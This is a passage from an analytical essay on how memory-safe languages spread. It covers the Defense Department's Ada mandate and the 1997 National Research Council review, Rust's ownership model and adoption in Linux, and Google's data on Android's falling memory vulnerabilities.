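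The department's policy ranked off-the-shelf packages ahead of Ada, so more software became exempt from the mandate as the commercial market grew. William Perry, defense secretary in the mid-1990s, then told the services to buy commercial equipment whenever possible. Keller, writing for the trade magazine *Military & Aerospace Electronics*, reports that many in industry took this as permission to scrap Ada. He also calls enforcement of the mandate "lackluster and spotty".

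Increasing returns favoured C in other ways. C compilers were easier to build and sold more copies, so they were usually the first to appear for a new processor, and Ada compilers were often the last. Early Ada compilers were also slow, unreliable and expensive. A 1996 survey of more than 2,300 colleges with computer science courses found only 285 that taught any Ada, including just 6 of the 53 leading American programs. About 90,000 of the 1.92 million professional programmers in the United States used Ada.

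The department had made some of this worse by placing Ada technology under export controls at first and paying for tools aimed at its own contractors, so outsiders had trouble getting a compiler. A good free compiler, GNAT, became available only in the 1990s, with support from the department's Ada Joint Program Office. By then many companies had evaluated Ada, rejected it and invested in something else.

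### The 1997 study

Emmett Paige Jr., the assistant secretary of defense responsible for computers, asked for an outside review, as Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) reported. The National Research Council's committee included representatives of two firms that sold Ada products. It compared the features of several languages, heard testimony from military and industry projects, and collected what data it could find on cost and defects. The defect rates favoured Ada (figures are defects per thousand lines of code):

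| Software | Ada | C | C++ | Fortran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers and tools | 0.10 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Embedded weapon systems | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | – |
| Military information systems | 3.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 | – |
| NASA engineering software | 2.10 | – | – | 4.80 |

Lines of code are a poor unit for comparing languages, since one language may need more of them to do the same job. The first row comes from a study by Stephen Zeigler that allowed for this. It compared more than a million lines of Ada and C from one company and found that Ada took 16% more lines per feature (109, against 94 for C). C had 6.8 times as many defects per line, and therefore about 5.9 times as many per feature (6.8 / 1.16). By the same method, a feature in C cost 1.37 times as much.

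The National Research Council considered this one of the two soundest comparisons, because Zeigler had also checked for differences in the programmers' ability and the difficulty of their work. But Zeigler worked for Rational, which sold Ada compilers, and the study covered a single, highly skilled organisation. The other comparison came from NASA, where Ada projects had less than half the defect rate of Fortran projects. The Ada projects also seemed at first to cost less because they reused more code, but NASA's Fortran teams made comparable gains when they adopted the same approach to reuse. Both Zeigler and NASA concluded that other factors, such as design and testing, mattered more than the language.

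Boeing's experience was less favourable. Ada accounted for 70% of the lines of code developed for the 777 airliner, and the company found no correlation between the language a system was written in and the number of problems in it.

The committee admitted that it could not determine from the data how much the choice of language affected a project. Contractors and consultants kept most of the figures private, and they counted lines of code and defects in different ways. There was much more data on Ada projects than on C projects, and perhaps only the good projects had reported any. The committee's conclusion that Ada was better for weapons therefore rested partly on anecdotes and expert judgment. The defect counts also combined memory errors with all other errors, so we cannot tell from them how much of Ada's advantage came from its memory checks.

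The National Research Council committee recommended that the department keep the Ada requirement for "warfighting" software, such as weapon control and electronic warfare, and drop it for everything else. It based this advice on who else was writing similar software. Commercial products could rarely replace warfighting software, and the department already had about 50 million lines of Ada in its weapon systems, roughly a third of all its weapons code, along with contractors who knew both the language and the work. The committee also recommended applying the requirement to subsystems rather than whole systems, and moving decisions about exceptions into a general review of each project's engineering plans.

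The requirement was to come with money. The committee told the department to spend about $15 million a year on Ada or abandon the requirement altogether. More than half would pay for tools for critical software, and the rest for things like teaching, interfaces to commercial products and a central support office. The National Research Council justified the sum with a deliberately cautious estimate of what it cost to maintain the existing code:

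```
Without the investment:  50 million lines x 8% changed per year x $40 per line
                         = $160 million a year
With the investment:     $160 million x 0.92 (better tools) x 0.92 (more experience)
                         = about $135 million a year
```

On these assumptions, spending $15 million would save $25 million. But the two 8% improvements came from general models of software costs, and nobody had observed them in Ada projects that received such funding. The department instead planned to cut its Ada budget from $10 million in 1994 to essentially nothing by 1998.

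### What happened when support ended

Paige ended the Ada requirement for all software, including weapons software, in a memo of April 29, 1997, reproduced in Garlington (1997), *Paige memo on USDoD Ada usage*. Projects were to consider Ada among other languages and no longer needed a waiver to choose a different one. The law did little to prevent this, because it had always applied only where Ada was cost-effective and had always allowed exemptions.

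The Ada Joint Program Office, which had promoted the language since 1980, then lost its funding. Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* reported that the office, with a budget of about $4 million a year, would close in late September 1998 and hand much of its work to an association of Ada vendors. Anthony Valletta, Paige's acting successor, told Congress that Ada was a commercial success and no longer depended on government projects, although the committee had concluded that the market alone would not sustain it. A former head of the office said that more than 7,000 military personnel had learned Ada with its support and that this training would disappear.

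Paige said he dropped the mandate because it had turned engineers against Ada. According to Keller, Paige thought they would be more willing to accept the language if the department only recommended it. An executive at Rational agreed that the change might reduce hostility. Ralph Crafts, who worked for another Ada vendor, replied that nobody had enforced the mandate and that without a strong policy the department would slide back towards the "software anarchy" of the 1970s.

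Three years later there were signs of a recovery. *Ada business rebounds in post-mandate software world* (Keller, 2000) reports a Green Hills Software vice president as saying that the company's Ada business was growing by 40 to 50% a year and that the mandate might have put off customers outside government. But he also said that overall demand was not growing quickly and that Green Hills was picking up work as competitors reduced their support for Ada. The company's growth could therefore have come from gaining market share rather than from growth in the market.

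Ada seems to have lost ground within the Defense Department once it was optional, when it should have gained ground if resentment of the mandate had been the main obstacle. Route Fifty reported in 1998 that the department was increasingly turning to C and C++ because they were cheaper. Lockheed Martin had used Ada for the F-22 fighter, developed under the mandate, but it wrote much of the flight software for the later F-35 in C++. The resentment was probably real, but the price of tools and the supply of programmers look like better explanations for Ada's difficulties.

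Ada has nonetheless survived for almost three decades after its mandate ended. The Ada Rapporteur Group, which maintains the standard and does not sell compilers, has produced a fifth draft of another revision. This work suggests that Ada is still in use, although it does not show how much software people write in it.

### A commercial failure or a success in its niche

The mandate can be read as a failure because Ada never spread to commercial software. The department had wanted it to, and had invited experts from around the world to help design the language partly for that reason. By the mid-1990s, Ada accounted for an estimated 2% of applications in the United States. The department's purchases could not change what banks and software companies found convenient, and the department's share of the software market was shrinking.

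On a more favourable reading, the mandate succeeded where the department controlled the market. By the 1990s Ada was the most common language in mission-critical defence software. Other organisations with similar needs also adopted it. Boeing chose Ada in 1985 after comparing several languages, and the Federal Aviation Administration issued an action notice in October 1989 requiring it for new air traffic systems. Without Ada, much of this software would presumably have been written in C, assembly language or older military languages, mostly with fewer checks.

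The second reading is closer to the truth, but it gives the mandate too much credit. The Pentagon did not require Boeing to use Ada, so Boeing's choice suggests that a good language for critical systems would have found some users without a mandate. But Boeing did need someone to design the language and create a market for compilers, which the department did with its money. Even within the department, where Ada was required, C became the second most common language without ever appearing on the approved list. The National Research Council could not tell how much of the fall in the number of languages in use was due to the requirement and how much to changes in the wider industry. There is therefore a strong case that the department steered its own niche, but most of the evidence suggests it did so through its spending and purchases rather than the rule.

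## How Rust's advocates built an alternative to C and C++

The Pentagon had required the use of Ada, but Rust's developers could not require anyone to use Rust, so they needed a language that C and C++ programmers would choose. Adopting Rust requires less of those programmers than adopting Cyclone or Singularity did. Rust programs run about as fast as C programs, and a team can add Rust to existing C software one component at a time. In exchange, programmers have to work with a compiler that rejects many programs a C compiler would accept.

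### Ownership and borrowing

Every value in a Rust program has one owner, usually a variable. The compiler inserts code that frees the value's memory when the owner reaches the end of its block. Assigning the value to another variable, or passing it to a function, moves the ownership, and the compiler then rejects any use of the old name. Other code can borrow the value, which means using it through a reference without owning it. No reference may outlive the value it refers to.

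This program repeats the mistake in the C session example:

```rust
fn main() {
    let session = String::from("Ada");  // session owns the text
    let user = &session;                // user borrows it
    drop(session);                      // drop takes ownership and frees the memory
    println!("{user}");                 // user would now point to freed memory
}
```

The first line of the function makes `session` the owner of a piece of memory that holds "Ada". The second borrows `session` by storing a reference to it in `user`. The compiler determines that the borrow must last until the `println!` line, where the program last uses `user`. But the line before that passes `session` to `drop`, which would free the memory while it is still borrowed. The compiler reports that it cannot move out of `session` because it is borrowed, and produces no program. If the last two lines are swapped,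 the code compiles.

Another rule lets a value have, at any time, either any number of read-only references or a single reference that allows changes. The compiler therefore rejects Klabnik's loop, which removes items from a list while going through it. The rule also prevents data races in safe code, because a race requires one thread to write to memory that another thread is using.

Rust's compiler works out in advance when each value can be freed, so the program doesn't need a garbage collector to search memory while it runs. For structures with no natural single owner, such as a network in which several nodes share a neighbour, the programmer can choose reference counting. This keeps a tally of a value's owners and frees the value when the tally reaches zero.

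Memory-safe programs can still fail. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel, gives an example in his 2026 slides (Kroah-Hartman, *Rust and Linux*) of code that puts five numbers in a list and then tries to read a sixth. The run-time check stops the program before it reads the wrong memory, but in a kernel, stopping can crash the whole machine.

### Unsafe Rust and calls to C

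The compiler cannot verify everything a systems programmer needs to do, such as writing to the fixed address that controls a piece of hardware. Programmers put such code in a block marked `unsafe`, where they can follow raw pointers like those in C. The borrowing rules still apply to ordinary references inside the block. Programmers usually wrap the block in a function that callers cannot misuse, as in Rust's standard list type. One faulty block can corrupt memory anywhere in the program, but reviewers know which lines to check for the fault.

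Calls to C functions also count as unsafe, because Rust's compiler has only a declaration of each function's name and argument types. The tool bindgen generates these declarations from C header files. A programmer can also mark a Rust function so that C code can call it like any C function. Rust needs no garbage collector and very little run-time support, so a compiled Rust file can replace a compiled C file in the same program.

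This weakens the lock-in that Arthur described, because Rust programmers can keep using C libraries, although they must write and maintain the declarations.

### From a side project to a foundation

Graydon Hoare (not the Tony Hoare who defended bounds checks) worked for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and began Rust in 2006 as a personal project. TechSpot's *How a broken elevator led to one of the most loved programming languages available today* reports that he wanted a fast language that would minimize memory errors after a software fault stopped the lift in his building and he had to climb 21 flights of stairs. *Graydon Hoare*, a short online profile, says he worked on Rust quietly until Mozilla began to sponsor it in 2009.

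Mozilla had its own reasons for supporting Rust. A browser handles pages from untrusted sources, so its memory errors are dangerous. Mozilla also wanted Firefox to spread its work over several processor cores, which can easily cause data races in C++.

Early versions of Rust had a garbage collector for some values. The developers removed it before version 1.0, which made the language suitable for kernels and firmware, where Java was rarely used. Hoare had stepped down as leader in 2013. The profile quotes him as later saying, "The Rust I wanted had no future." He has said he would have traded speed for simplicity. Left to himself, Hoare might well have built a safe language that systems programmers ignored.

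Rust 1.0 came out in May 2015. Firefox first included Rust code in August 2016, in a component that reads video files, and in November 2017 it gained a new engine, written in Rust, for working out the style of web pages. Mozilla had tried twice to make the old C++ engine run in parallel and failed. Mozilla later counted 69 security bugs over the lifetime of Firefox's style code and judged that Rust would have prevented 51 of them.

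In August 2020 Mozilla laid off about 250 people, roughly a quarter of its staff, including several who worked on Rust. Unlike Cyclone and CCured, Rust survived, because other large companies had begun to depend on it and some hired its developers. Amazon, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Mozilla launched the Rust Foundation in February 2021 to support the project. Graydon Hoare wrote in *10 Years of Stable Rust* that calling himself surprised would be "a vast understatement".

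### Safety, speed and fun

Rust's advocates have rarely promoted it for safety alone. In 2015 the project's website listed speed first, then the prevention of crashes and thread safety. The current slogan refers to "reliable and efficient software" and does not mention memory. In the project's 2023 survey, 86% of respondents who used Rust at work said their employer had chosen it to build relatively correct, bug-free software, and 83% cited performance.

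Kroah-Hartman's slides end with two benefits of Rust, first that it is more fun for the kernel's maintainers and second that it makes Linux more secure for users. Java had a similar appeal for its early customers at Ciba, who were glad to be rid of leaks and dangling pointers. Safety did motivate Graydon Hoare and part of Mozilla's spending, but most users seem to have wanted working programs without giving up the speed of C. Rust offered both, and without that technical achievement, a security campaign would probably have persuaded few systems programmers.

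### Building tools and paying for replacements

Much of what people call Rust advocacy was work on software and documentation. Meyerovich and Rabkin had found that programmers care most about libraries when choosing a language, and Rust's developers made libraries unusually easy to use. A tool called Cargo downloads the libraries a program needs, builds the program and runs its tests. Volunteers and staff also wrote a free textbook and worked hard on the compiler's error messages, which often suggest a correction.

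The Rust Survey Team's *2025 State of Rust Survey Results* (2026), based on 7,156 completed responses from November and December 2025, gives some idea of how this has worked. Many respondents found the compiler's longer explanations of errors useful, which surprised the team. Slow compiling and heavy use of disk space remained among the main complaints, while trouble with debugging fell from second place to fourth. Most answers were within a percentage point of the previous year's, and most people who had stopped using Rust seemed open to coming back. But the respondents were volunteers who follow Rust closely enough to fill in a long questionnaire, so the sample probably includes few programmers who looked at Rust once and left. The team warns against extrapolating from the results.

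The Internet Security Research Group, the non-profit behind the free certificate service Let's Encrypt, pays more directly for new software. Its Prossimo project picks critical components written in C, raises money and hires programmers to write memory-safe replacements, usually in Rust. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund has given it about $1.5 million. Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, gave $530,000 for Rustls, a library that encrypts internet connections. For comparison, the National Research Council wanted the Pentagon to spend $15 million a year on Ada.

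Funding can produce a safe component, but its adoption also depends on whether someone who controls a widely used product wants it. Prossimo paid for the initial work on a Rust version of sudo, which Linux users use to run commands as an administrator, and Ubuntu made it the default in October 2025. Let's Encrypt itself keeps its servers' clocks accurate with a Rust program from Prossimo. In 2020 the group paid for work that let curl, a very widely used tool for transferring data, handle web requests with a Rust library. Curl's developers announced four years later that they were dropping it because hardly any users had asked for it and few programmers knew both C and Rust well enough to finish the work.

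### The argument over Linux

Linux is a good place to look for the effects of persuasion because hundreds of companies contribute to the kernel and none controls it. Developers had also tried to add support for another new language, C++, in the late 1990s, without success, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News*.

The case for Rust began with security. At a Linux conference in 2019, Alex Gaynor and Geoffrey Thomas said that about two-thirds of the kernel's vulnerabilities came from memory errors, according to Slashdot's *Rust in Linux's Kernel 'is No Longer Experimental'*. In July 2020 Nick Desaulniers, a Google engineer, proposed that kernel developers discuss official support for Rust. The idea was to write new drivers and other new components in Rust and leave mature C code alone. Google then paid Miguel Ojeda, through Prossimo, to work on the project full time. Linus Torvalds,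 who created Linux and has the final say over its code, accepted basic Rust support as an experiment in version 6.1, released in December 2022.

Many maintainers, the people responsible for particular parts of the kernel, disliked the plan. Techzine's *Rust enters the Linux kernel but its adoption is leveling off* describes two practical objections. Far fewer contributors know Rust than C, so bugs in Rust code would be harder to get fixed. And whenever a C interface changes, somebody has to update the Rust declarations to match. Kroah-Hartman is more positive about the second point in his slides, saying that writing Rust code for an old C interface forces people to review that interface again.

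The dispute peaked in early 2025. Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the code that lets devices read and write memory directly, refused to accept a Rust interface to it. Hector Martin, who led an effort to run Linux on Apple's computers, took the dispute to social media. When other developers objected, he replied, "If shaming on social media does not work, then tell me what does". Torvalds rebuked him, and Martin resigned as a kernel maintainer. Less than a month later, Torvalds told Hellwig that nobody had to work with Rust, but that a maintainer could not stop Rust code elsewhere in the kernel from using his interface. The Rust interface went into Linux 6.15.

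Public pressure therefore lost the project a capable developer and probably hardened some opponents. Torvalds's compromise worked because the Rust developers were offering to maintain the extra code themselves, though there were few of them. In the December talk *Rust for Linux*, Ojeda (2025) counted about seven active core team members and 300 people who had submitted Rust patches. By comparison, 1,918 developers contributed to a single nine-week kernel release in 2024.

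By the time of that talk, the kernel contained six Rust drivers, including one for Nvidia graphics chips and a version of Binder, which passes messages between programs on Android phones. The senior maintainers had just agreed that Rust in the kernel was no longer experimental. Ojeda hoped the decision would persuade companies to let their kernel developers spend time learning Rust. That was sensible, since few employers will train people in a language that the kernel might drop the following year.

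Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, said at the same summit that his project was about a year away from requiring Rust for new drivers, according to DevClass' *Rust boosted by permanent adoption for Linux kernel code*. In June 2026, Kroah-Hartman told a conference that some subsystems would accept new drivers only in Rust and that the C version of Binder would soon be removed, according to a ZDNET report quoted in Slashdot's *Rust Will Help Linux Succeed and Makes Coding Fun, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman* (2026).

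### How much of the kernel is Rust

Linux still contains very little Rust. The first four rows below come from *Lines by C vs Rust* (tux3, 2026), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN. The last row comes from Kroah-Hartman's slides.

| Version | Lines of Rust | Share of C, assembly and Rust |
|---|---|---|
| 6.16 | 26,999 | 0.08% |
| 6.17 | 32,699 | 0.09% |
| 6.18 | 49,466 | 0.14% |
| 6.19 | 108,478 | 0.30% |
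| 7.1 (test version) | 113,000 | 0.31% |

The commenter jokingly extended the trend until Rust made up 113% of the kernel in version 7.11, but growth slowed almost at once. In the same discussion, LWN editor daroc (2026) pointed out that most of the jump in 6.19 came from syn, an existing library that the developers copied into the kernel. Phoronix's *Linux 7.2 introducing the Rust zerocopy library to eliminate more unsafe code* reports more than 40,000 new lines in version 7.2, which, like 6.19, brought in a library.

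Linux 7.3 followed on October 18, 2026, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*. Its first test version had 40.98 million lines, by the count in 凤凰网's *Linux 7.3-rc1代码逼近4100万行* (2026), a Chinese news report. A rough estimate of Rust's share is:

```
113,000 (in 7.1) + 40,000 (added in 7.2) = 153,000 lines
153,000 / 40,980,000 = 0.37%
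```

This leaves out any Rust code added in version 7.3, so the true figure is probably close to 0.4%. The total includes comments and blank lines. About 16% of it is code for AMD graphics chips, and much of that code is long lists of hardware definitions.

New code is a better measure of steering than share of all code, because nobody planned to replace the old C. By the LWN editor's figures, the kernel gained a net 90,329 lines in C source files and 12,914 in Rust between versions 6.17 and 6.18, before syn was added. Rust therefore supplied about an eighth of the growth. This comparison covers only one release, and it leaves out C header files and the work of changing existing C. C is still the default for new work in the kernel as a whole, but Rust is close to becoming the default for a few kinds of driver.

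Compiler support limits how much further Rust can spread in the Linux kernel. Linux runs on some old or unusual processors that Rust's main compiler does not support, so developers cannot yet use Rust for parts that every kernel needs unless they also keep a C version. Two projects are trying to solve this by connecting Rust to GCC, the compiler most often used to build Linux. Ojeda wrote in the LWN discussion that even after one of them succeeds, kernel developers will probably wait for Linux distributions to include it.

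### How many flaws Rust would have prevented

Kroah-Hartman says he has seen every security flaw the kernel project has catalogued in 25 years, and he thinks Rust would have caught 80% of them. In his slides, he calls this an "unscientific opinion". His estimate is higher than Gaynor and Thomas's two-thirds, partly because he also counts flaws other than memory corruption.

One of his examples is a Bluetooth flaw from 2024. A C function returned a null pointer when it failed to create a connection record, and its caller used the pointer without checking it. The fix took four lines. A Rust version would return either a record or an error, and the compiler would not let the caller use the record without handling the possible error. In most cases the programmer can do that by typing a question mark, which passes the error on. In another of his examples, a C function returned early and skipped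 its cleanup. Rust does most cleanup automatically when an owner goes out of scope.

The estimate is less informative about attacks. The kernel project assigned about 13 catalogue numbers a day in 2025, and its policy is to give one to almost any bug that could conceivably affect security. A null pointer bug, for example, usually crashes a machine rather than giving an attacker control of it. If Rust is better at preventing minor flaws than serious ones, it would reduce attacks by less than 80%. Nobody has published the classification of flaws needed to settle this.

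Torvalds is more guarded in public. He acknowledges Rust's advantages over C but warns against assuming that it can fix every error (Campos Ortiz, 2026, *Linus Torvalds, creador de Linux, advierte sobre los límites de Rust*). A program can obey every ownership rule and still do the wrong thing. Within weeks of the Rust version of sudo's debut in Ubuntu, its developers fixed two security flaws, neither of which was a memory error. One could display a partly typed password on the screen. Kroah-Hartman would not disagree, since he describes the remaining 20% as the logic bugs he would rather spend his time on.

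### The case against evangelism

Armin Ronacher, a well-known Python programmer who calls Rust probably his favourite language, thinks its community has become too attached to purity. In *Seeking Purity* (Ronacher, 2025), he complains that people used to ask whether code was memory-safe and now ask whether it achieves safety in the approved way. They frown on `unsafe` blocks even where Rust's designers intended them. Kernel developers who have spent decades learning to write careful C hear that their work is inherently flawed, and they resent it.

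He compares this with the move from Python 2 to Python 3, which began in 2008. The new version handled text differently and could not run much of the existing code. Enthusiasts wanted everyone to switch at once and at first loudly rejected writing programs that ran on both versions. Ronacher argued for writing such programs and took years of abuse for it. He thinks the migration eventually worked because people compromised and because Python 3 improved as they used it for real problems. He expects that forcing people who are not ready will produce a backlash.

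He is right about tone, as the episode with Martin shows, but his technical comparison is weaker. A program could not mix Python 2 and Python 3 modules, whereas Rust and C can share a program indefinitely, so Rust's design already allows the gradual path he recommends. Nobody controls C the way Python's developers controlled Python 2, which they stopped supporting in 2020. Dislike of `unsafe` is not only snobbery, because reviewers must check each block for errors the compiler would otherwise catch. That is why the kernel's developers brought in a library to remove some of these blocks.

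The difficulty of learning Rust is a more serious objection. Matt Welsh, who ran a startup and had taught computer science at Harvard, told an interviewer that developers "pay a heavy tax" when they use it (Farrow and Welsh, *Interview with Matt Welsh*, 2023). People who know Java can pick up Kotlin or Swift quickly because the languages are similar, but few have seen anything like Rust's rules about how long a reference lasts. Programmers with Rust experience were also hard to hire. Welsh agreed that a Rust program that compiles probably has no memory errors, but he thought most startups would lose more from slower development than they gained, since they do not write software for space stations or surgical robots.

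That is probably good advice for a startup, but it isn't a reason to choose C. Kotlin and Swift are memory-safe too, and a company that can tolerate automatic memory management has many easier choices than Rust. Welsh's reasoning applies less well to browsers and kernels, where a garbage collector is often impractical and where users suffer much of the harm from a flaw. Rust may also be getting easier to adopt, because an AI coding agent that can write it spares the programmer some of the learning. Niko Matsakis, one of Rust's main designers, writes in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* that the language is "a really good fit" for such agents (Matsakis, 2026).

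Ronacher is "absolutely sure" that within 30 years people, or machines working for them, will mainly use memory-safe languages where C and C++ now dominate. He is much less sure that the language will be Rust.

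## Platform owners and the rule for new code

Google is a platform owner, an organisation that controls what goes into a widely used product. It decides what code enters Android, the phone operating system built around the Linux kernel, and employs most of the people who develop Android's core. Linux itself has no such owner to tell its contributors to use Rust. Google has published several years of figures on Android's languages and flaws, which are the best evidence available of what a platform owner can change.

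### Why Android's programmers had a reason to switch

Large parts of Android were already in Java, but the lower layers were in C and C++. Around 2019 the Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code. Google (2024) says the team made this decision because memory flaws were becoming more costly and complex to manage, and it does not name an executive behind the decision.

In April 2021 Google announced that programmers could use Rust for the Android operating system itself. Memory errors still made up about 70% of Android's high-severity vulnerabilities, despite heavy spending on finding and fixing them (Google 2021). About half of the memory bugs were less than a year old when found, so old code was a smaller problem than its quantity suggested. Android also contained tens of millions of lines of C and C++, and rewriting them was "simply not feasible" even if every engineer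 on the team did nothing else. Supporting Rust for new code took 18 months of preparation, because the team had to maintain new compilers, adapt its tests and train developers.

Google still allows C++, and its programmers write a great deal of it, but Android's Rule of 2 puts C++ at a disadvantage in the most exposed places. Under this policy, C or C++ code that reads data from an untrusted source has to run in a sandbox, a separate process with so few permissions that an attacker who takes it over can do little. Sandboxes use memory and slow the phone down, and Rust code can do without one. When the team wrote software in Rust for a new short-range radio, ultra-wideband, it could run the code inside an existing process, which saved several megabytes of memory.

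Meyerovich and Rabkin had suggested that safety does little to attract programmers to a language because they don't see the benefits. The Rule of 2 partly solved this problem, because a team that chose Rust could see at once that it had one less sandbox to build.

### How flaws decay

People gradually find and fix the flaws in a piece of code. If they find a constant fraction of the remaining flaws each year, the number left shrinks exponentially, like a radioactive substance with a half-life:

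```
fraction remaining = 0.5 ^ (years / half-life)
```

Suppose that the flaws have a half-life of 2.5 years and that programmers add no new unsafe code. After six years, or 2.4 half-lives, about 19% of the flaws would remain (0.5 ^ 2.4 ≈ 0.19), even if nobody rewrote any of the old code.

The number of memory flaws falls faster than their share of all flaws. Suppose people at first find 76 memory flaws and 24 other flaws a year, and six years later they find about 14 memory flaws a year. If the number of other flaws is still 24, the memory share has dropped only from 76% to 38%. If the number of other flaws has halved, the memory share is still 55%.

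Google's own simulation used a figure of 2.5 years too, but as the average lifetime of a flaw. For exponential decay, the half-life is about 0.69 times the average, or 1.7 years here, so flaws disappear faster than in the illustration. The best independent estimate is slower. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, studied more than 5,000 catalogued flaws in 11 open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and Chromium. They used the projects' version histories to estimate when each flaw entered the code and when somebody fixed it. An exponential curve fitted the lifetimes well, with an average of 1,501 days and a half-life of 1,041 days. The three assumptions give these results:

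| Assumption | Half-life in years | Left after 5 years | Left after 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 2.5 | 25% | 19% |
| Google's simulation | 1.7 | 14% | 9% |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 2.85 | 30% | 23% |

The middle column is the source of a claim Google often repeats, that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The lower number uses the lifetimes from the independent study, and the higher one uses lifetimes from Android and Chromium.

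Companies stop writing unsafe code gradually. Google's simulation assumes that the codebase doubles every six years and that new work takes ten years to move to memory-safe languages. In the simulation, the amount of C and C++ keeps growing for a while, but the number of memory flaws falls because the unsafe code is getting older on average.

Some independent evidence supports the idea that code improves with age. Shi, Zou and colleagues found in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* that both projects became less vulnerable over the years, although their developers did not necessarily write safer new code.

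But these lifetimes cover only flaws that somebody found. Old code may hold many others, and a better search tool could expose many of them at once. An automated testing tool found two of the oldest flaws in the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, both in Linux's USB drivers, after more than 13 years. In 2026 Hackaday's *This Week In Security* described a severe flaw, a use of freed memory, in the code that sets up Linux network connections. The flaw dated back to version 4.4, released in January 2016.

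The study also found that the average age of flaws at the time of repair was rising by about 43 days a year. The researchers thought the more likely explanation was that projects were adding flaws at least as fast as they were fixing them. The average age could also have risen because projects had nearly stopped adding flaws and were mostly fixing old ones, but then the shape of the distribution should have changed, and it didn't. Their explanation is consistent with Google's argument, because decay reduces the total only if fewer new flaws replace the old ones.

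### Android's record

Android's security bulletins listed 223 memory flaws in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to Google (2022). By September 2024 that year's count was 27, which the company projected to 36 for the full year. The Hacker News (2025) later gave the 2024 total as under 50. The number and the share together imply how many other flaws there were:

| Year | Memory flaws | Share of all flaws | Other flaws (implied) |
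|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 150 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected) | 24% | about 115 |
| 2025 | – | under 20% | – |

The last row comes from *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), published in November, when that year's figures were nearly final. Jeff Vander Stoep works on Android at Google.

The well-known fall in memory flaws' share of all flaws, from 76% to 24%, therefore happened both because memory flaws became much rarer and because other flaws became more common. If there had still been only 70 other flaws in 2024, the share would have been about 34%. The number of memory flaws is the better measure of progress, and it fell by 84% on Google's projection, or by at least 78% if the 2024 number was just under 50.

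The remaining memory flaws matter more than their share suggests. In 2022 they were 36% of Android's vulnerabilities but 86% of those rated critical and 89% of those an attacker could exploit remotely. Over the preceding few years, memory flaws had also made up 78% of the Android flaws that attackers were known to have used. Unlike the 70% figure, this one covers actual attacks.

An attacker still needs only a few flaws. Project Zero, Google's security research team, recently took control of a Pixel 10 phone, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security*. The team used a known flaw in a Dolby audio decoder and a new one in the video chip's driver that let ordinary programs write directly to the kernel's memory. Google fixed the flaws 71 days after the team reported them.

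Google does not seem to have published a comparable share for 2026. Monthly patch totals are a poor substitute because they depend on when researchers report flaws and when Google chooses to release the fixes. Google's October update fixed 25 vulnerabilities (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*), and its November update fixed more than 200 (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). Android's security is unlikely to have changed that much in a month. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company fixes the highest-risk flaws first.

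### How much of the fall came from the languages

Rust cannot explain most of the early decline. Memory flaws had fallen by 62% by 2022, a year after Google announced support for Rust. In Android 13, released in 2022, about 21% of new code written in C, C++ or Rust was in Rust. Android 13 was the first version in which most new code across all languages was memory-safe, and much of that code must have been Java and Kotlin, which programmers had other reasons to use.

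The decline was also suspiciously fast. Under Google's assumption about how long flaws last, 14% of them would have remained after five years if Android had stopped adding unsafe code altogether in 2019. The number projected for 2024 was 16% of the 2019 number, even though Android's programmers added plenty of C++ in those years, and until 2023 far more of it than Rust. Either flaws in Android disappear faster than Google assumed, or something besides the change of languages helped. Google acknowledged that the results were better than in its simulation, "potentially" because of its efforts to make the existing C and C++ safer.

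Google made several such efforts. It gave Android a hardened memory allocator, Scudo, which makes errors like the one in the session example harder to exploit. It also added tools that detect memory errors on phones in use, and expanded fuzzing, which feeds a program many random or altered inputs to see whether it crashes. Google says these measures cannot explain the change by themselves, because other projects adopted them and saw no major shift in the kinds of flaws they had. It does not name those projects, but the share of Microsoft's flaws that were memory errors barely changed in over a decade of similar work, and Alexopoulos and colleagues found that modern fuzzing had no noticeable effect on how long memory flaws survived in Linux.

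Google concluded in 2022 that the change of languages was "a major factor", but cautioned that correlation does not prove causation. That seems right. An outsider cannot say how large a factor it was, because Google collected all the data and there is no similar phone system whose developers kept writing C++ for comparison.

### One near-miss in five million lines

According to Vander Stoep, Rust code in Android has over 1,000 times fewer memory vulnerabilities per line than C and C++ code. By late 2025 Android contained roughly 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory vulnerability. It was a buffer overflow in unsafe Rust code in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads AVIF images. Google fixed it before any public release. Scudo would have made it impossible to exploit anyway, because it places inaccessible memory around the buffer, so the overflow causes a crash.

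One flaw in 5 million lines is 0.2 per million. For C and C++, Vander Stoep uses a historical figure of about 1,000 per million.

A rate based on a single flaw is uncertain. If flaws turn up independently, the 95% interval for the expected number extends to about 5.6. Even at that upper limit, the rate would be 1.1 per million lines, around 1/900 of the rate for C and C++.

The figure for C and C++ is less reliable than the one for Rust. In 2022 Google reported more than one vulnerability per thousand lines in "many" C and C++ components, such as media, Bluetooth and short-range wireless code. These are among the most dangerous parts of a phone. If the whole system had that density, 20 million lines would contain 20,000 memory vulnerabilities, about 90 years' worth at the rate of the 2019 bulletins. The bulletins don't list every flaw, but the true average is probably still much lower than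 Google's figure. If it is 100 per million lines, Rust's advantage could be as little as ninetyfold.

Google also chose where to use Rust, mostly in new components, which programmers could design cleanly. But these included security-sensitive components such as the store for encryption keys, and Google says it would otherwise have written them in C++. Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws. Given Google's average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years, people should have found a little over half of the flaws in two-year-old code, which would explain a factor of about two. None of these objections comes close to accounting for the difference.

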